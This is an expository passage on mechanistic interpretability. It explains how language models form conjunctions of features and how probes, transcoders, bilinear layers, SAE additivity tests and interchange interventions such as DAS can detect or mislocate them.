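Linear probes can detect interaction components that are too small to matter much for reconstruction. Sam Marks used them in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* to test the claim, which Marks considered absurd, that language models represent the XOR of two properties even when they have no evident reason to compute it. The inputs were statements about cities, some containing the word "not", and each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:". A linear probe on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. If the activation were only a sum of separate contributions from the two properties, a linear probe could classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, which is 75% accuracy when the combinations are equally common.

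The result also held for text ending in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed", but it may not hold everywhere. One commenter tried the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews in another model. Probes reached over 90% accuracy on each part but only 75% on the XOR. Another commenter reported that accuracy in Pythia-70M exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training.

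High accuracy doesn't mean that the component is large. The XOR probe for h given earlier has a weight of −2/γ on c. If γ is 0.1, this weight is 20 times as large as the weights on the parts, but the probe still works perfectly when there is little noise along c. In Marks's data, the XOR of "Alice" and "not" only became visible from about the sixth principal component, while "not" and "Alice" appeared in the first and third. (Principal components are the directions in which the activations vary most, in descending order.)

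How well a probe transfers gives a better idea of the practical effect. A truth probe that Marks trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, so the speaker's name hardly affected the truth direction. A probe trained on affirmative statements did much worse on negated ones, which agrees with Vicidomini's result.

One explanation Marks considered was that the XOR might appear by chance, because a large network applies so many non-linear functions to its inputs. Marks tested this by shuffling LLaMA's weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but no longer beat the 75% baseline on their XOR, so training seems to matter. Marks preferred, with some reservations, the explanation that the model computes many useful features that are each slightly correlated with the conjunction, and that a probe adds up these weak signals. Reaching near-perfect accuracy on such an arbitrary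 pair would take a large number of these features.

Commenters suggested other mechanisms. An attention head that carries information about both properties has to divide its attention between them, so it may write less of A when B is present. Alternatively, early layers may compute many arbitrary combinations because they have no information about which ones later layers will use. If so, the combinations should be rarer in models trained to be sparse, except where a later layer uses them. Negation is also a special case. "Not" reverses the meaning of many other properties, so combining it with them may be useful, but that wouldn't explain "true" and "banana".

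### Interaction components from random weights

Later theoretical work shows that a network can produce such components even without training. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random weights almost certainly contains the AND of every pair of its inputs, provided that only a few inputs are active at once. For each pair, a weighted sum of the neurons recovers the AND with a small error. The sum gives a positive weight to neurons whose two input weights have the same sign, and a negative weight to the others. When both properties are present, two weights of the same sign add up to a larger input, positive or negative, than two weights of opposite signs. ReLU sets the negative inputs to zero, so the same-sign neurons have a higher average output than the others.

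Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network on this task. It had 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and had to compute all 4,950 pairwise ANDs with 1,000 neurons. Each neuron ended up with roughly two different input weights, such as 0.1 and −0.25. Calling two of the inputs "blue" and "square", and ignoring the others, gives four types of neuron:

| Weights for blue and square | Neither | Blue only | Square only | Both | Contrast |
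|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.10 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

No neuron in the table is active only for blue squares. But adding the first and last rows, subtracting the two middle rows, and multiplying the result by four gives exactly "blue AND square". The same neurons are used for every other pair, with the remaining inputs acting as noise. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the output weights, a similar pattern of output weights emerged, so the first layer supplied the conjunctions without being trained to.

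A weighted sum of the same neurons' outputs can also give XOR, but its largest weight is 13.3, compared with 4 for a single property. Training usually penalises large weights, so a probe for one property will tend not to use the XOR. Newgas suggests this as one reason probes often transfer to new data even when the XORs are present.

The theorem concerns the neurons of one wide layer that receives clean inputs, so Marks's shuffled LLaMA does not necessarily contradict it. In a residual stream, a random layer's output may be too weak relative to the rest of the stream. A commenter who passed synthetic features through ten random MLPs found XORs only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Trained transformers often have such redundancy, so training could strengthen these by-products without the model using them.

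Hänni and colleagues conclude that a successful probe may not be strong evidence that a network uses a concept, even if the direction explains 80% of the variance. They give the same warning about SAE latents. For "blue square", a sensible baseline would be the contrasts for unrelated pairs, such as "blue" and "Alice", measured at the same layer with the same number of inputs. If the contrast for "blue square" is no larger, interference is enough to explain it.

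The contrast can also help interpret the SAE latent. One can project the parts out of the latent's decoder direction and compare what remains with the contrast from held-out inputs. The two should point the same way if the latent has picked up γc, and should show no consistent match if it only merges the parts. Very weak by-products are unlikely to produce a match, because the sparsity penalty leads the SAE to leave them out.

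## Finding where the network computes the conjunction

A contrast at one layer can show that the activation contains an interaction component, but not which step produced it. If the network computes "blue square", at least one layer must receive an activation without that component and add it. Finding the layers and neurons responsible would show, without relying on an SAE, how the conjunction arises.

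### How a layer can form an AND

As R2 showed, one neuron is enough:

ReLU(xA + xB − 1)

GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, works almost as well. But giving every pair of properties its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 properties. A network can also use the same neuron for more than one pair, as the one that Newgas trained did.

In a transformer, the parts of a conjunction often start at different tokens. An MLP processes each token's vector separately, so it can't combine "blue" with "square" until an attention head has copied one to the other's position. An attention head can also compute a conjunction itself. If one property determines how much attention a token receives and another determines what the head copies from it, the head's output depends on their product.

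### Comparing the contrast before and after a layer

The residual stream is a running sum, so the contrast adds up in the same way:

contrast after = contrast before + contrast of attention output + contrast of MLP output

If the contrast is near zero before a layer and clearly different from zero after it, the layer has added an interaction component, and the last two terms show whether it came from attention or the MLP. The same comparison works inside the MLP, between a neuron's input and its output. Three neurons show what can happen (values are for neither part, A only, B only and both):

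| Neuron | Input | Contrast | Output | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes the AND | −1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Passes on an existing AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Stays silent | −3, −1, −1, −1 | −2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

One could not tell the top neuron from the one below it by their outputs alone. The change in contrast alone would also be misleading, because the silent neuron has the largest change (+2) but contributes nothing.

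### Michael Jordan, Tim Duncan and Michael Duncan

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) used this kind of comparison to study how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. Few studies have looked for ANDs inside a language model in as much detail.

The team used about 1,500 athletes with two-token names. They reduced the relevant part of the model to five MLPs, in layers 2 to 6, acting at the surname token. The input to these MLPs is a vector for the first name plus a vector for the surname, so the contrast between first name and surname starts at zero. The output indicates basketball, baseball or American football, and it was correct for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

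Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan played basketball, but the model shouldn't predict that a Michael Duncan or a Tim Jordan did. An additive code can't separate the two players from the two recombined names, because high scores for both players would force a high score for at least one of the other names. A weighted sum can't pick out only black circles and white triangles for the same reason. The MLPs therefore have to add something that depends on the whole name.

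The team considered two explanations. In *single-step detokenization*, individual neurons combine the tokens of a name and directly write the facts about that person. Each neuron does this for several athletes. A neuron that handles both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan might compute "(Michael or Tim) and (Jordan or Duncan)", which wrongly includes Tim Jordan, but other neurons handle other sets of athletes, so the errors average out while the correct facts add up. In *hash and lookup*, early MLPs first turn every name, known or not, into a vector that has little in common with the vectors for similar names. Later MLPs then look up facts from that vector, so a lookup neuron can respond to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without responding to Tim Jordan or Michael Duncan.

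### What the team refuted

Single-step detokenization implies that the five MLPs work in parallel. To test this, the Google DeepMind team replaced the signal from one MLP to another with its average, leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance dropped significantly, especially for signals from layer 2, so later MLPs depend on the output of earlier ones. This result alone refutes only the simplest version of the hypothesis, since layer 2 might just transform each token's vector in a fixed way that later layers rely on.

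The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person, because the AND of the two names is the same each time. The Google DeepMind team tested nine facts about Michael Jordan, including his team, his shirt number and the state where he went to college. They set one neuron at a time to its average activation and recorded how the log-probability of each correct answer changed. The correlations between the effects on different facts were very low, except for a moderate one between the year the NBA drafted him and the year of an Olympics he played in, perhaps because both answers are years.

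The most direct test measured the non-linear excess, the team's name for the interaction contrast. For Michael Jordan, they took a neuron's value on his name, subtracted its averages over about 100 other Michaels and about 100 other Jordans, and added its average over about 10,000 names with neither. They calculated this before and after each neuron's GELU. To avoid counting silent neurons like the one in the table, they treated a negative excess before the GELU as zero and included only neurons whose excess rose from there to after the GELU. They weighted each rise by the neuron's direct effect on a later attention head that extracts the sport, and summed the results.

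If single-step detokenization were right, this sum should account for nearly all the excess that reaches the sport read-out through that head. Its median share of the total over all neurons was about 23%. Most of the excess therefore came from neurons that received an AND, at least in part, from earlier MLPs. The calculation involves many choices about filtering and averaging, and the team warned against relying on it too heavily, although they report that other choices gave similar results. Together with the other two tests, it makes a strong case against the single-step account.

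### What stayed unresolved

Hash and lookup did better, but the results did not fit its pure form, in which the early MLPs only scramble names. In that case, a linear probe on their outputs should predict the sport no better than chance, which is 33%. A probe was right about 50% of the time on the original sum of the two names, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Early MLPs also produced longer output vectors for known names than for unknown ones, which a hash that ignores the training data would not do.

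The team also tested whether the MLPs break the additive structure of names. They took the midpoint between an MLP's outputs for two athletes, swapped the surnames, and measured how far the midpoint moved. For Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, this distance is

½‖f(Michael Jordan) − f(Michael Duncan) − f(Tim Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan)‖

which is half the length of the interaction contrast. They divided it by the distance for arbitrary unknown names in place of the swapped ones. A result of 0% means that the output is additive, and 100% means that the swapped names are no closer than random names. Most MLP outputs were at 60–70%. The residual stream, which also retains the original sum, went from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6.

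This is close to ideal evidence because the contrast starts at zero and grows with each MLP. In the reduced model, an SAE latent for "Michael Jordan" could therefore only be a merger of two names at the input to layer 2, but after layer 6 it could also contain an interaction component.

But the growth is weak evidence of anything specific to Jordan. The team got similar results when they started from unknown names, so the MLPs also produce interaction components for people the model has no facts about. MLPs with shuffled weights reached 20–40%, so some of the effect comes from simply having a non-linear layer, though training clearly increases it.

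The team concluded that early MLPs probably do some hashing while also starting to identify the sport, and that this mixed account is extremely hard to falsify. In one attempt to test it, they removed from each athlete's activation everything in the span of the other athletes' activations, and a neuron that favours baseball players still performed above chance on what remained. This seemed to show that the neuron used information unique to each athlete, but they later realised that the activations were noisy enough for some of a shared "baseball" direction to survive the removal. Nanda and colleagues consider their more ambitious goal of explaining how the neurons look up these facts mostly a failure.

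### Assembling words from fragments

Later work has made more progress on a simpler conjunction, the pieces of a single word. Early layers turn several tokens into a representation of one word or name, a process called *detokenization*. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to 2022 work on multi-token and compound words, and shows that some aspects of the process are visible in a model's weights without running the model on any text.

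In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token, such as "poor" into "po" and "or". They then measured the cosine similarity between the activation near the end of the network and the one for the intact word. The similarity was 0.91 for "po-or", so the model largely recovered the word, but only 0.48 for "err-or".

"Po-or" and "err-or" share their last token, so any difference at that position must come from the token before it. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of a single attention layer from the "po-or" run into the "err-or" run, a technique called activation patching, and measured whether the result moved towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, patching attention in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap. For pairs that share their first token, such as "fo-lder" and "fo-od", patching attention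 closed only 1%, but patching the MLP in the same layer closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier token, and the MLP combines it with the current one.

As a control, they used ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", which don't need to become one word. On a measure that works for both cases, patching attention closed 6.2% of the gap for phrases and 50.8% for split words. They found the same division of labour in twelve models from eight families, though in some models the process took up to ten layers.

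This gives a more precise location than *Fact Finding* did for the step where the tokens combine, but it doesn't measure the interaction contrast, because each pair varies only one token and the score measures similarity to a known word. A two-by-two design would also need the swapped fragments, most of which aren't words. Busigin and Pinter also scaled the MLP's output up and down and found a smooth effect, which they take as evidence against a discrete lookup. However, the scaling happens after the neurons apply their thresholds, so it shows more about how later layers respond than about how the MLP forms the word.

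The method also needs a single-token version of each word for comparison. Names like "Michael Jordan" don't have one, so it is still unknown whether the same process assembles them.

### Transcoders

For most conjunctions, nobody knows in advance which neurons to examine. A transcoder offers a way to search for them. It looks like an SAE, but instead of rebuilding its own input it takes an MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output:

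z = ReLU(Ex + c)

ŷ = Dz + b

Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty on z. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that they did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes these per-layer transcoders from cross-layer ones, whose latents also help predict the outputs of all later MLPs.

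A transcoder latent's weights show which inputs it combines. Suppose a latent's encoder direction has an inner product of 1 with both v(blue) and v(square), and its constant is −1. Then it computes ReLU(xA + xB − 1), and we can see this without any activating examples. We can read an SAE's encoder in the same way, but it describes only how the SAE detects the combination, while a transcoder has to reproduce what the MLP does with it.

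This requirement doesn't prevent merging. Suppose separate neurons in an MLP write a vector p for blue and a vector q for square. A transcoder can use two latents, or one "blue square" latent that writes p + q, and the sparsity penalty again favours the single latent. Its weights then describe an AND that the MLP doesn't compute.

Small changes to the input can expose the difference. If blue becomes slightly stronger, the MLP's output moves along p, but the merged latent moves it along p + q. The Jacobian, the matrix of all such sensitivities, therefore differs between the two. Olah added a penalty for this difference to the transcoder's training loss,

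‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

and in the absolute-value example it removed the latent for the repeated input. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match in real models, because neurons that serve several features at once blur the Jacobian.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) uses the Jacobian to check transcoders for real language models. It finds that many latents closely copy a single MLP neuron, and that in late layers these copies often account for more than half of all latent activity. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The copies alone also reached about 0.3, while all other latents together reached about 0.05. The other latents were also less likely to reappear when training started from a different seed.

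This matters for conjunctions because many of them seem to be among the other latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for 1,500 bigrams, or two-word phrases. For 75.6% of them, the best transcoder latent was most active on the phrase itself, but almost none had an individual neuron that was. Neurons could still detect the phrases very well (0.988, where chance is 0.5), but they responded more strongly to other things. The model may represent these phrases across many neurons, or the transcoder may be merging words that the MLP treats separately. Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain how far the original model represents the phrases. The low Jacobian similarity favours merging, though they report it only for the other latents as a whole, not for the bigram latents separately.

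A cross-layer transcoder can also misrepresent the number of steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that these transcoders could collapse multi-step computations into single steps. The AND in *Fact Finding* is this kind of computation, since several MLPs contribute to it.

### Bilinear layers

Some MLPs don't need a transcoder, because their weights already list every pairwise interaction. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied layers in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input:

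g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The layer's output in any chosen direction is then xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights and the direction. Let x = m + xA·a + xB·b, where m is everything else in the activation. Working out the four cases gives

contrast = 2aᵀQb

All terms that contain m cancel. In a ReLU layer, the contrast depends on the background, because m brings each neuron closer to its threshold or further from it. In a bilinear layer it is a fixed number for each pair of directions, which anyone can calculate without running the model. (Here x is the layer's input after normalisation, so a and b have to be directions in that input.)

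Pearce and colleagues also split Q into eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, which turns the output into a sum of squares:

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

An exact AND needs two of these terms. If a and b are perpendicular and have length one, the term for the eigenvector (a + b)/√2 equals 0, ½, ½ and 2 when neither, only A, only B and both are present. The term for (a − b)/√2 equals 0, ½, ½ and 0 in the same cases. Subtracting the second term from the first and halving the result gives 0, 0, 0 and 1.

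They tested the method on an image classifier whose known rule was to answer "true" for images that resemble either a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. They recovered the target image from the weights with a single eigenvector. In a language model, they combined the weights with SAE latents for the layer's input and output, and found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next token after "not". One can read this interaction between two properties directly from the weights, provided the input latents aren't themselves composites.

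Current language models rarely use purely bilinear layers, although Pearce and colleagues report that these perform only slightly worse than the usual kind. Most use gated MLPs, where a neuron multiplies one weighted sum by a non-linear function of another. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, when such a neuron is strongly active, it behaves almost like a bilinear one and responds mainly to the sum or difference of its two input directions. If one direction is "blue" and the other "square", the neuron multiplies the two properties but appears to respond to a + b, much like R2.

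### Many ANDs in few neurons

According to the theory of computation in superposition, a network can compute a conjunction across many neurons, so looking for a single "blue square" neuron may fail. Hänni and colleagues give an explicit construction in which each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two of its inputs are. Averaging the neurons that connect to both "blue" and "square" then gives the value of "blue AND square".

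Suppose there are 1,000 properties and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each property with a probability of 5%. About 25 neurons connect to both blue and square. When only these two properties are present, all 25 output 1. If blue appears with an unrelated property instead, about 5% of the 25 also connect to that property, so their average output is about 0.05 instead of 0. A typical neuron connects to 50 properties and so takes part in 1,225 ANDs. The layer makes the ANDs of all 499,500 pairs available with about one neuron for every 50 pairs, as long as few properties are present at once.

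In this construction, a researcher who studied one of the 25 neurons would see it respond to a confusing mixture of pairs, and removing it would change the average by only 4%. The conjunction has a clear direction in the layer's output but no dedicated neuron. Hänni and colleagues cite earlier work that found some evidence of this pattern in language models, where small groups of neurons represented bigrams but individual neurons did not.

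Sharing has limits. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) studies networks that compute many chosen ANDs in parallel. According to the summary in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the number of neurons needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of ANDs, while the number needed only to store features can grow with the logarithm. For a million ANDs, the square root is 1,000 and the base-2 logarithm is about 20, ignoring constants and smaller factors. If networks face similar limits, they can store far more conjunctions than they can compute in one layer. This is a reason to doubt that every composite latent in a very large dictionary reflects its own computation.

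Trained networks don't have to follow these constructions. Newgas found that every neuron contributed to every output, even in a network with 4,950 neurons, enough for each of the 4,950 pairs to have its own. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were active at once, some networks, especially narrow ones, learned roughly 0.4(xA + xB) instead of the AND. This function outputs 0 when neither input is active, 0.4 when one is and 0.8 when both are, so its contrast is zero. Training a network to output ANDs therefore doesn't guarantee that it computes any.

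The training loss can also affect whether neurons share work. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes experiments that traced a network's apparent ability to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons to an unintended linear term in the task. Without that term, a network trained on squared error computed half of the functions and ignored the rest. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) instead used the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily. In the resulting network, each function used its own small set of neurons, and different functions shared neurons. These functions were ReLUs of single inputs rather than ANDs, and language models are trained with neither loss. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) notes that having far fewer neurons than features is consistent with several mechanisms, so counting them can't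 identify which mechanism a network uses.

### Conjunctions that nothing uses

A complete account of how a layer forms "blue square" would not show whether any later step depends on it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls this the gap between existence and use. The Google DeepMind team made the same point about the latents that Bricken and colleagues found for "the" in mathematical texts. If a model has one direction for "the" and another for mathematical text, an MLP will probably represent their intersection whether or not the model uses it.

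The neuron that favours baseball players is an example of further evidence. This layer 5 neuron distinguishes baseball players from other athletes with a score of 0.89, where chance is 0.5. The attention head that extracts the sport reads its output, and replacing the neuron with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The model therefore uses this neuron's output, at least for baseball players. But the neuron also responds to the word "External" in "External Links", so a label based on athletes alone would be incomplete.

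## Intervening on the parts separately and together

A common way to test whether a network uses an SAE latent is to delete the latent's contribution from the activation and see whether the output changes. For a "blue square" latent, this test can't distinguish a dictionary artifact from a genuine conjunctive feature. If one latent supplies all of a + b + γc, deleting it removes blue (a), square (b) and the interaction component (γc) at once, which changes every later computation that uses any of them. Changing the parts and the interaction component one at a time is more informative.

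### Five changes to one activation

The interventions start from the activation for a blue square, a + b + γc. The vectors a′ and b′ stand for "red" and "circle", and r is a random direction. All the vectors have length one, and all except r are perpendicular to each other. The table gives the predicted values of the three readers from earlier. R1 responds to blue and square separately, R2 applies a threshold to their sum, and R3 takes its input only from c.

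| Change | New activation | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | a + b + γc | 2 | 1 | γ |
| 1. Swap blue for red | a′ + b + γc | 1 | 0 | γ |
| 2. Swap square for circle | a + b′ + γc | 1 | 0 | γ |
| 3. Swap both | a′ + b′ + γc | 0 | 0 | γ |
| 4. Remove the interaction component | a + b | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Add a random change of equal size | a + b + γc + γr | about 2 | about 1 | about γ |

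Removing γc changes only R3. The output's interaction contrast on real inputs can't separate R2 from R3, because it is non-zero for both. In step 4, however, R3 drops to zero because the activation stored the conjunction, while R2 stays at 1 because it forms the conjunction later. A reader that both uses the stored conjunction and forms its own, such as ReLU(a·h + b·h + c·h − 1), drops from 1 + γ to 1.

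Steps 1 to 3 are still necessary because step 4 affects neither R1 nor R2. The contrast over the first four rows is 0 for R1 (2 − 1 − 1 + 0) and 1 for R2. It is also 0 for R3, since swaps inside the activation leave γc in place. Swapping only the parts would therefore miss a genuine conjunctive feature.

Step 4 removes the contrast ĉ, which is estimated from inputs other than the ones under test. If c isn't perpendicular to the parts, removing it affects the other readers too. With γ = 1 and a cosine of 0.3 between c and a, the removal lowers a·h by 0.3. Projecting the parts out of ĉ first avoids this.

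Step 5 measures the effect of a random change of the same length. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has an inner product of about 0.04 with a given reader's direction, so the change should have almost no effect. Swapping one part moves the activation by √2, so the random change used as its control must be longer. The interaction vector of an unrelated pair, scaled to the same length, is a stricter control because activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

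### Whether the effects of latents add up

Ma and colleagues ran an experiment similar to this protocol, but they removed the contributions of SAE latents instead of swapping known parts. For each prompt, they removed a random subset of the 16 most active latents at one layer and token. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and measured a single number, such as the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one.

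They did this for 384 selections per prompt. They fitted an additive model, with one fixed effect per latent, to 256 of the results and tested it on the other 128. The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the share of the variation that the best additive model leaves unexplained:

SAR = Var(output − best additive prediction) / Var(output)

Even a perfect AND has a SAR well below 1. Suppose the only two latents are "blue" and "square", and the output is R2. The four possible selections give 0, 0, 0 and 1. An additive model explains two thirds of this variance, so SAR is 1/3, compared with 0 for R1.

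The three main models were Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The six behaviours were copying a name, subject–verb agreement, choosing a pronoun, recalling a fact, comparing numbers, and working out which of two people received something. Four smaller models and several layers brought the total to 57 settings. The median SAR was positive in all of them. SAR can't be negative, so this would mean little without a control, but SAR was zero to within rounding error when Ma and colleagues replaced the output with a linear function of the activation. At one fixed layer in each main model, the medians ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so adding up the separate effects explained at least 92% of the variation for a typical prompt.

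Ma and colleagues also tested whether this near-additivity depends on the SAE's choice of directions. They mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new vectors with the same sum and the same span, then repeated the deletions. The SAE's latents had a lower median SAR than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of main model and behaviour. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the medians were 0.0218 for the latents and 0.1196 for the mixtures. The gap was much smaller for number comparison in the same model, where the medians were 0.0646 and 0.0656.

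Much of the remaining variation came from pairs of latents. Adding a term for every pair raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs from 0.9782 to 0.9959 on average, and improved it in all 18 combinations. Adding the same number of terms for randomly chosen triples did worse every time.

Interactions were much stronger when Ma and colleagues added directions to Llama instead of deleting contributions. They measured its accuracy on 1,400 exam questions under 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions. SAR was 0.64, and pair terms raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78. But in five of the 14 subjects, including law and mathematics, the pair terms made predictions for new combinations less accurate.

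A non-zero SAR doesn't show that any of the latents is composite, because it reflects a later non-linear step, as with R2. SAR can also be zero when the conjunction is genuine. If the SAE has separate latents for a, b and c, R3 depends only on the latent for c, so SAR is zero because a single latent's effect is trivially additive.

Merging latents can even lower SAR. In a network with R2, separate latents for "blue" and "square" give an SAR of 1/3, while a single "blue square" latent gives zero because the interaction is then inside one unit. The comparison with mixtures therefore shows that SAE latents are better units than arbitrary directions, but it doesn't show that they are the network's own parts.

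SAR also depends on the size of the edit and the layer where it is made. Deleting only half of each contribution lowered SAR in eight of nine settings. SAR usually fell from early to late layers, but it also fell for the mixed vectors, which suggests that the fall is partly due to less computation remaining after the edit.

### Swapping a part between two inputs

Deleting "blue" leaves a square with no colour, which the network may never encounter. An interchange intervention instead takes the replacement from a second input. If P is the projection onto a subspace that is supposed to carry colour, the new activation is

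h(new) = P·h(source) + (I − P)·h(base)

With a blue square as the base and a red circle as the source, this gives a′ + b + γc, as in step 1.

The hard part is finding P. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it by gradient descent, adjusting the subspace until swaps produce the answers that a hypothesis about the network predicts. The share of swaps that do so is called interchange intervention accuracy. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that DAS located such variables best, while SAE latents did no better than individual neurons.

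Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, introduce a method, PSI, that learns the subspace from the model's own answers and needs no list of correct ones. They compare it with the published benchmark results. These are some of the accuracies for Gemma 2 2B, in per cent and averaged over layers:

| What the swap replaces | Position of the correct option | Carry in addition |
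|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 33 | 26 |
| Whole activation | 44 | 29 |
| Selected SAE latents | 51 | 32 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 33 |
| DAS subspace | 77 | 31 |
| PSI subspace | 76 | 38 |

The random subspace serves as step 5 here, and it shows that an accuracy of 33% can be meaningless. The carry is more relevant to conjunctions because it depends on two digits jointly. No method did much better than chance on it in this model. In Llama 3.1 8B, which is far better at addition, DAS reached 54% and PSI 52%. The two methods also performed about equally well on multiple-choice questions when Muratore and Mathis gave them the same data and training time.

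Step 1 requires the swap to change the intended part and leave the other part unchanged. *SAEBench* (2025) tests this on SAE latents with a task called RAVEL, for example by making a model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language spoken there. *HyperDAS* (2025) describes the two scores. Cause is the share of swaps that change the targeted attribute, and Iso is the share that leave an untargeted one unchanged. An SAE that has only composites for colour and shape should score badly on Iso, because moving its "red circle" latent into a blue square changes both properties.

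A subspace learned on squares can capture the interaction component c along with colour, because c also distinguishes a blue square from a red one. Swapping "colour" would then also remove c, and step 1 would no longer be separate from step 4. Learning the subspace from blue and red circles avoids this.

Even when a subspace works well, the model may also have other ways of reaching the answer. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces for the position of the correct option on questions whose options were labelled with letters, then tested them on questions labelled with digits. Inserting the position from a digit question into a letter question worked for 92–96% of pairs. When the position was inserted into a digit question, the model's answer matched it only 45–49% of the time. The model normally answers 95% of digit questions correctly, so it must also be using something else on them.

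### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can produce the predicted answer through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose direction d differs between two inputs, but nothing downstream reads it. Direction e can affect the output, but it is zero on both inputs. Swapping either one alone does nothing. Now swap along their sum, v = (d + e)/√2, from a source where d has the value 1 into a base where it is 0. The activation changes by

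(1/√2)·v = 0.5d + 0.5e

The difference along d has activated e, which changes the output. A search for directions that change the output, such as DAS, can easily find v.

Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2 Small. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. They used DAS to find a single direction in the layer 8 MLP that carries the order of the names. Swapping activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the reduction was only 13.5%. Swapping the MLP's whole activation slightly increased the preference.

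A direction in the residual stream after the same layer passed these checks. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model came to prefer the other name. Without the component that later heads ignore, it reduced the preference by 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where no information can bypass the edit.

The same mechanism could make a by-product look like a conjunctive feature. If the network produces c but no later computation uses it, c can take the place of d, and a search could combine c with a dormant direction that affects the output. Step 4 is less prone to this error if ĉ comes from the contrast, because the contrast doesn't select ĉ for its effect on the output.

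Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these cases illusions. They also question the check itself, using a toy network whose three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x and the output weights 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit carries x to the output, but removing the component of its direction that the output ignores leaves only 20% of the effect.

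This figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one restores the full effect, but the same is true of the direction through the first two units, which works only by activating the silent second unit. Without rescaling, that direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful one. The check can't identify the faithful direction with or without rescaling, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point. The example is extreme, though, because only one direction affects this network's output.

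Wu and colleagues also point out that the swap in GPT-2's MLP changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. In their factual-recall experiments on a larger GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues derived each direction from a single pair of facts, so it may have been overfitted. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones. The two groups agree on most of the GPT-2 results. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they reached 70% accuracy in the layer 8 residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

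Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how readily DAS uses dormant pathways by adding them to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which swaps depended on them. On a pronoun task, 81–100% of DAS's successful swaps depended on the added pathways when these produced unusual activity in individual neurons. On subject–verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 17–76% in the larger models. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers reduced the share on the pronoun task to under 5%.

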